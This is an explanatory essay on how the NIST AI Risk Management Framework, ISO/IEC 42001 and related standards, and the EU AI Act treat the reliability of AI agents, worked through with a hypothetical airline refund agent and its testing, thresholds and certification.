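NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. *AI RMF Core* (NIST, 2023) sets out the framework's four functions. Under "govern", an organisation assigns responsibilities and decides how it will handle risk. Under "map", it works out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under "measure", it tests the system and tracks the risks, and under "manage" it acts on the results. NIST divides each function into numbered outcomes but says they are not a checklist.

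NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) has the clearest definition of reliability of the three. It adopts the engineering definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723, under which a reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for the others. A system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements for its intended use. NIST also describes reliability as a goal for the overall correctness of a system's operation, so a wrong refund counts as a reliability failure. The planned ISO/IEC specification for AI reliability, by contrast, excludes correctness.

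NIST writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". This rule is hard to reconcile with NIST's 2021 draft trust formula, which let strong characteristics make up for weak ones. The weakest-characteristic rule is better for an airline to follow than the formula.

Two of the numbered outcomes matter most for reliability. MEASURE 2.5 calls for an organisation to demonstrate that the system it will deploy is valid and reliable, and to document where the results may not apply outside the conditions in which developers built it. MEASURE 2.6, on safety, calls for evidence that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can fail safely, especially when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. The safety metrics should reflect reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and how quickly staff respond to failures.

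Neither outcome includes a number. Another outcome, MEASURE 2.3, lets organisations measure performance "qualitatively or quantitatively". The tolerance in MEASURE 2.6 comes from MAP 1.5, under which each organisation determines and documents its own. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) states that the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, and that organisations should follow the law and the rules of their sector where these exist and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance themselves.

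Suppose two airlines apply the framework to similar agents. One uses the specification described earlier, and the other does as little as it can.

| NIST outcome | Careful airline | Careless airline |
|---|---|---|
| Document the risk tolerance (MAP 1.5) | At most 1 serious failure in 1,000 requests | "Low" |
| Specify the scope of use (MAP 3.3) | Refunds up to $500, on bookings for up to nine people | "Customer service" |
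| Test under conditions like real use (MEASURE 2.3) | 4,742 past requests in the same mix as real traffic | 50 requests that staff made up |
| Monitor the system in use (MEASURE 2.4) | A script recalculates standard refunds, and clerks check 300 cases a month | A manager reads the complaints |
| Show that it is valid and reliable (MEASURE 2.5) | At most 1 serious failure in the main test | 48 of the 50 requests succeeded |
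| Keep risk within tolerance and fail safely (MEASURE 2.6) | Database permissions block bulk deletion, and clerks take over when the agent stops | Managers agree that the risk is low |

The careless airline's testing would fall short of NIST's framework, which calls for rigorous testing with measures of uncertainty. These matter because two failures in 50 tests are compatible with a failure rate as high as one in eight. But the framework is voluntary and NIST issues no certificate, so the airline can say it follows the framework without anyone checking the right-hand column. The framework does call for assessments by independent assessors "and/or" internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, so an expert from another department would be enough.

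The framework also doesn't require organisations to record how much a system is used. MAP 5.1 calls for them to document the likelihood of each impact, drawing on sources such as past use of similar systems and public incident reports. As the AI Incident Database shows, organisations can't work out a likelihood from incident reports without also knowing how much the systems were used.

Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations should document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. The careful airline would have to write down that it cannot directly measure how often its agent will destroy the booking records, and that its limit of 1 in 10 million depends on multiplying two separate test results. This record would be useful because readers could see which part of the airline's case to question.

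### Is the framework about to change?

NIST is revising the framework, but the 2023 text is still current. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) now carries a notice that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This would presumably affect GOVERN 3, which covers workforce diversity, and perhaps MEASURE 2.12 on environmental impact. The instruction gives no reason to change the outcomes on reliability. NIST's AI programme page, updated on 30 September 2026, announces no new version.

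Voluntary guidance can have legal effect. Dhiman notes that Colorado's original AI Act recognised both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, until the state repealed and replaced the law in 2026. If other legislatures adopt similar provisions, courts will have to decide what counts as following a framework.

### NIST's newer drafts

NIST publishes "profiles" that adapt the framework to particular uses. The first, published in July 2024, covers generative AI. According to Dhiman, it identifies twelve areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions.

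A profile for critical infrastructure is at an early stage. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a two-page concept note that NIST released in April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) write that the profile would help operators of systems such as power plants choose ways to manage AI risks, and then give developers requirements they can act on. They list deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the stringent requirements in these sectors. They promise "measurable steps", but the note contains no failure rates or response times.

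Deterministic behaviour will be hard to get from a language model. In the Princeton experiments, agents gave different results on repeated runs even with the temperature set to zero where the provider allowed it. Determinism also doesn't guarantee correctness, since an agent that misreads the same fare rule every time is deterministic. Graceful degradation and fail-safe operation are more practical requirements for the airline because it can write tests for them. For example, it could require the agent to stop and call a clerk within 30 seconds if the payment system times out. It could then test this by cutting the connection 299 times in a test copy of the system. If the agent stops every time, the airline can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails to stop in at most 1% of timeouts.

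NIST has also published two drafts about testing. It announced the first, AI 800-2, in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft gives voluntary practices for each stage of automated benchmarking, from choosing objectives and benchmarks, to running the tests, to analysing and reporting the results.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the group behind the twelve reliability metrics, points out that NIST's own framework makes reliability part of the base of trustworthiness, while the draft concentrates on capability. The comment asks NIST to make reliability a separate objective of testing and repeated runs of each task a basic requirement. The draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

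Both are partly right, because repeated runs answer only some questions. Suppose the airline has a budget for 1,000 test runs and its agent succeeds on 90% of them. With the variances used earlier for benchmark scores, running 200 requests five times each estimates the success rate on future requests with a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. Running 1,000 different requests once each narrows the margin to 1.9 points, so the airline should not repeat requests if it only wants the failure rate. But a single run of each request can't show whether the agent is patchy (always fails on the same requests) or erratic (fails on different requests from run to run). To learn most of both, the airline could run 1,000 different requests once and then repeat the roughly 100 that failed, along with a sample of those that succeeded.

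The comment also asks NIST to recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the range of severity, not only averages. The draft already lists two related practices as emerging: measuring worst-case behaviour and releasing full transcripts. Measurement alone does not determine how reliable an agent must be. The group suggests that reliability thresholds should inform deployment decisions, as they do for aircraft, but it does not propose any.

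The second testing draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, August 2026), describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. A "TEVV-Athlon" is a set of "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts an organisation wants to measure. For the airline, an event might be a batch of replayed refund requests, a tool might be the script that recalculates them, and a block might hold the data on wrong amounts.

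The order of the stages is the main idea. Corporate Compliance Insights explains that an organisation first states its objectives and organises the evaluation around them. It then defines what to measure and designs the assessment before taking measurements and interpreting the evidence. An airline that started with a ready-made benchmark might learn how well its agent solves airline puzzles without finding out whether it skips identity checks.

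NIST is also drafting a proposal for a TEVV standard to submit to voluntary standards bodies. NIST says the standard will use requirements that each organisation defines and will not focus on specific methods. The careless airline could therefore set the objective "answer passengers politely", follow either process, and design a good test for that objective even though it is the wrong one.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its companions

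ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. Like the older standards for quality management and information security, it follows a cycle of planning, acting, checking and improving. Dhiman counts 38 controls under nine objectives. The organisation assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs and justifies leaving out the rest.

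One control requires the company to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems and which criteria it uses. Another covers operation, including performance monitoring. The standard sets no criteria itself. It takes its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989, including the looser definition of reliability as consistent intended behaviour.

Its strength is that an accredited body audits the company before issuing the certificate, which typically lasts three years, and returns every year for a surveillance audit. This is more outside checking than NIST's framework offers, and an airline can already get certified.

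However, the auditor checks the management system, not the agent. Suppose an airline sets a criterion of 95% correct refunds, tests the agent against it, records a result of 95% and reviews the figure every quarter. The airline has followed its procedure, even though the agent makes 500 wrong refunds a month. A good auditor might ask how the airline reconciled that criterion with its own risk assessment. But if the airline documented that it finds 500 wrong refunds acceptable, the standard contains no figure that the auditor could use to reject the criterion.

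Functional-safety standards also rely heavily on process, but they let a buyer tell a SIL 3 system from a SIL 1 system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no levels, so the careful airline's certificate would look the same as the careless one's.

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) is one of two companion documents that fill some of the gaps. It applies ISO's general risk-management guidance to AI, covering how to identify, analyse, treat and monitor risks. Because it is guidance, companies can't get certified against it. The most useful lesson an airline could take from this approach is to set its criteria before starting the assessment, since an airline that measures first may be tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

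ISO/IEC 25059, also from 2023, is a quality model, which is a structured list of the properties that make an AI system good. One is reliability, which covers maturity, availability, fault tolerance, recovery from failure and robustness. Functional correctness falls under a different property, so a crash would count against an agent's reliability, while paying the wrong amount would count against its correctness. The model extends an older one for ordinary software. A companion to that older model, ISO/IEC 25023, lists measures such as failure rate and mean time between failures. None of these documents sets a minimum score that a system must reach.

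ISO and IEC have measures of reliability, but not in the standard for which companies usually seek certification. Researchers who try to connect the two run into inconsistent terms. For example, *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) links test results to governance standards but classifies reliability as part of robustness, while ISO/IEC 25059 classifies robustness as part of reliability.

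### The EU AI Act

The Act bans some uses of AI and places most of its requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. These are either safety components in products the EU already regulates or systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit scoring, law enforcement and migration.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closer to a reliability requirement than anything in the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. It requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, so a provider must choose a metric and a threshold before it sees the results. A provider that stated both in advance could not quietly extend a test after a failure or lower the threshold to fit the score.

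But the provider still chooses the threshold, and the Act does not specify how many tests the provider must run or how confident it must be in the result. Suppose a provider sets a threshold of one failure in 1,000, runs 300 tests and sees no failures. It could report that the system met the threshold, even though, at 95% confidence, the tests rule out only failure rates above about one in 100, ten times the threshold. To prevent this, a regulator or a standard would have to require a confidence level along with the threshold.

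Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act suggests backups and fail-safe plans for this. The Act does not define reliability or require it separately.

Article 15's most useful rule for buyers requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. A company that buys a high-risk system will therefore get at least one performance figure. That figure may not be the one the company needs, because accuracy doesn't show how serious the errors are. An agent with 99% accuracy could misstate fare rules in the other 1% of cases, or it could send money to strangers.

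After release, providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform, including data from the organisations that use them. High-risk systems must also record events automatically. These logs should make it possible to count both failures and uses, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish or even calculate a failure rate. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days, but the authorities could receive many incident reports without knowing how much each system was used over the same period.

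The law requires less outside checking than people may expect. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. An outside body takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for products whose existing rules require one. Authorities can investigate afterwards and impose fines for breaches of the high-risk requirements of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

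### When do these rules apply?

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, so providers do not yet have to set a threshold under Article 9. The requirements were due to start in August 2026, but Dhiman explains that the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026. The requirements for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

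The delay is connected with the harmonised standards that are supposed to turn phrases like "appropriate level" into something engineers can apply. Once the EU has published the reference of a harmonised standard, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for delivering these standards. No draft reached public enquiry until October 2025, when the one on quality management did.

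Dhiman argues that legal conformity and voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certification cannot replace each other, because legal conformity concerns a particular system on the market and certification concerns a company's procedures. An airline could hold the certificate and still use a non-compliant system, or use a compliant system without the certificate.

### Would the refund agent be high-risk?

An airline's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Refunds aren't on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, and the "essential services" listed there are things like public benefits and credit. An airline using the agent in the EU would mainly have to make sure passengers know they are dealing with an AI system, and would not have to test the agent against a threshold.

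The answer could change if the agent judged callers' anger from their voices, because it would then probably count as an emotion-recognition system, which is on the list. The list also includes systems that screen job applicants or assign work based on people's behaviour, so the airline might face strict rules for the software that recruits its clerks but almost none for the agent that replaces them.

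Dhiman cites scholars who criticise the Act because a system's category depends mostly on whether its purpose appears on the list, and much less on how likely it is to cause harm or how bad the harm would be. For example, the refund agent could in theory destroy $50 million worth of booking records, but the list doesn't account for that.

The list does have the advantage that a company can read it and know in advance whether the rules apply, which it couldn't do if they depended on a calculation of risk. Many of the listed uses also involve harm that people may never notice. A job applicant whom software has wrongly rejected usually can't tell, whereas a passenger can see that a refund is $40 short. That is a good reason to regulate recruitment software strictly. It is less clear why the refund agent should be exempt from all testing, when an airline could meet a requirement like Article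 9's with a few weeks of clerks' time.

### Should a standard include a number?

NIST says it leaves numbers out because acceptable risk depends heavily on the application and there is no consensus on how to measure AI risk robustly. Measurements can also be oversimplified or gamed, people may come to rely on them in unexpected ways, and tolerances change over time.

The first reason is a strong argument against a single limit for all AI systems, because a limit that has to work for every kind of agent will be far too lenient for most of them. Raza and colleagues, for example, score systems on eight dimensions and add numerical vetoes, one of which gives a system the lowest possible safety score if its rate of unsafe actions reaches 20%. If the airline counted unsafe actions per request, its agent could take 1,900 of them in 10,000 requests and avoid the veto, which is 190 times the number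 of serious failures the specification allows.

Companies can also game a failure rate, and changing the denominator is an easy way to do it. Suppose the agent makes 10 wrong refunds in 10,000 requests, and each request takes eight tool calls. The airline can report a failure rate of one in 1,000 per request or one in 8,000 per tool call. If the limit were one in 5,000 "operations", the airline could meet it by counting tool calls as operations, but not by counting requests.

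Required scores based on what current systems can do go out of date as the systems improve. GPT-5.2 would barely have met a minimum score of 60% on the simulated airline tasks, while GPT-5.5 would have passed easily. Limits based on harm don't go out of date in the same way, because a passenger who receives $80 too little loses the same amount whichever model makes the mistake. Aviation has kept its limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for decades, despite major changes in how people build aircraft.

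Differences between contexts don't prevent a standard from requiring numbers. IEC 61508 covers very different kinds of equipment and makes engineers choose among four numerical bands. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a number but doesn't set it. A standard for AI agents could use either approach, and an airline would then have to give a figure where a careless one now writes "low".

If a standard sets no reliability figure, an organisation can be certified for its process while its product fails. Corporate Compliance Insights describes how organisations become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Questions turn into checkboxes, and finishing the process becomes almost as important as understanding what it was meant to reveal. An example would be the airline that has a valid certificate and issues 500 wrong refunds a month.

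Insurers have an interest in this problem because they pay when a well-documented product fails. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) call for prescriptive standards for AI agents, modelled on UL's standards for electrical equipment, and for a system to accredit auditors. They cite surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people about different things, so the gap is only suggestive. Trout also works for AIUC, which would benefit if insurers required its standard for agents. Still, an underwriter who knows only that a customer "follows the NIST framework" can't tell which column of the table the customer filled in.

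Process requirements are still useful. Faulty specifications were the most common cause of the control-system incidents in the HSE's study, and a company that documents a system's purpose, scope and tolerance is more likely to notice such a mistake. A failure count also comes late, after passengers have lost money. The two kinds of requirement work best together. The process makes the airline think about vouchers before it gives the agent a voucher tool, and the failure count shows whether that planning worked.

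Sector regulators may be able to combine them sooner than a general standard can, because they know how serious a failure in their industry would be. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026) covers banks' use of AI in areas including payments and customer service, and has components on testing, performance monitoring, and internal audit and independent challenge. A bank with a refund agent can therefore expect an examiner to ask about it. The examiner still needs a source for the limit, but can compare the bank's figure with those of other banks.

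### One refund agent under five approaches

The next table compares the three existing instruments with the two kinds of proposal discussed earlier, DeBardeleben's infrastructure-style controls and an industry body like NERC. The last column describes what such a body would do if it covered ordinary failures. None of the leading proposals for a frontier AI regulator would clearly cover them.

| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act | Infrastructure-style controls | NERC-type body |
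|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it apply to the refund agent? | If the airline chooses | If the airline wants a certificate | Yes, but probably not as high-risk | If the airline chooses | Only with a wider remit than current proposals |
| Does it define reliability? | Yes, as engineers do | Only as "consistent intended behaviour" | No | No | It would have to |
| Does it name a metric? | No | No | Providers of high-risk systems choose one in advance | No | Yes, the same one for every company |
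| Does it set a limit? | No, the airline documents its tolerance | No, the airline sets criteria | Providers of high-risk systems set their own | No | Yes, though perhaps only after some years of data |
| Does it require counts of failures and use? | Monitoring, but no count of use | Monitoring, but no count of use | Logs and monitoring for high-risk systems, but no failure rate | Logs, but no failure rate | Yes, in a common format |
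| Who checks? | Colleagues or outsiders, as the airline prefers | An accredited auditor, every year | Mostly the provider, with authorities able to investigate | A separate approver, who may work for the airline | Outside auditors, with fines for violations |

The infrastructure-style controls add detail about where to place protection. Under MEASURE 2.6 of NIST's framework, the airline should show that its agent can fail safely. DeBardeleben lists controls this could involve, such as narrow permissions and a stop switch outside the agent. An engineer can build these right away, but would find it harder to work from MEASURE 2.6 alone.

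Much of the rest of the proposals repeats what the standards already contain. The EU AI Act requires logs, human oversight and monitoring for high-risk systems, and NIST's framework covers oversight, monitoring and contingency plans for failures at suppliers. Only a few of DeBardeleben's seven controls would be new to an airline that had conscientiously followed either one. Google's plan for a frontier AI regulator overlaps with the standards too. Its auditors would at first check each developer against that developer's own safety framework, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks a company against its own procedures. The plan therefore has the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001, since a developer with an undemanding framework would pass.

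The existing instruments are stronger than the proposals on some points. DeBardeleben attaches no thresholds to his controls, whereas Article 9 will require providers of high-risk systems to set thresholds before testing. Accredited auditors are already auditing against ISO/IEC 42001, while the American proposals for a regulator are still bills, drafts and essays. NIST's definition of reliability is more precise than the wording of the White House accord, under which auditors assess whether systems work as their designers intended.

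The airline can borrow from the Act without being subject to it. Its contract with the agent's supplier could require that the metric, threshold, number of tests and confidence level be fixed before testing, and that the supplier declare a failure rate for each new version. A supplier that also sells high-risk systems in the EU will need to do some of this by the end of 2027 anyway.

A NERC-type body would add a common definition of failure across companies and a penalty for breaking the rules, neither of which an airline can arrange by contract. It could also collect data that nobody collects now. NIST's report on a workshop with more than 400 participants lists sharing information about AI incidents as an area for future work. Trout and colleagues want NIST to run a voluntary, anonymous reporting database like the one NASA runs for aviation, and the Princeton comment also cites NASA's system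 as a model.

Such a database would help engineers learn from each other's failures, but they could not calculate failure rates from it unless companies also reported how much they used their systems, as airlines do with flying hours.
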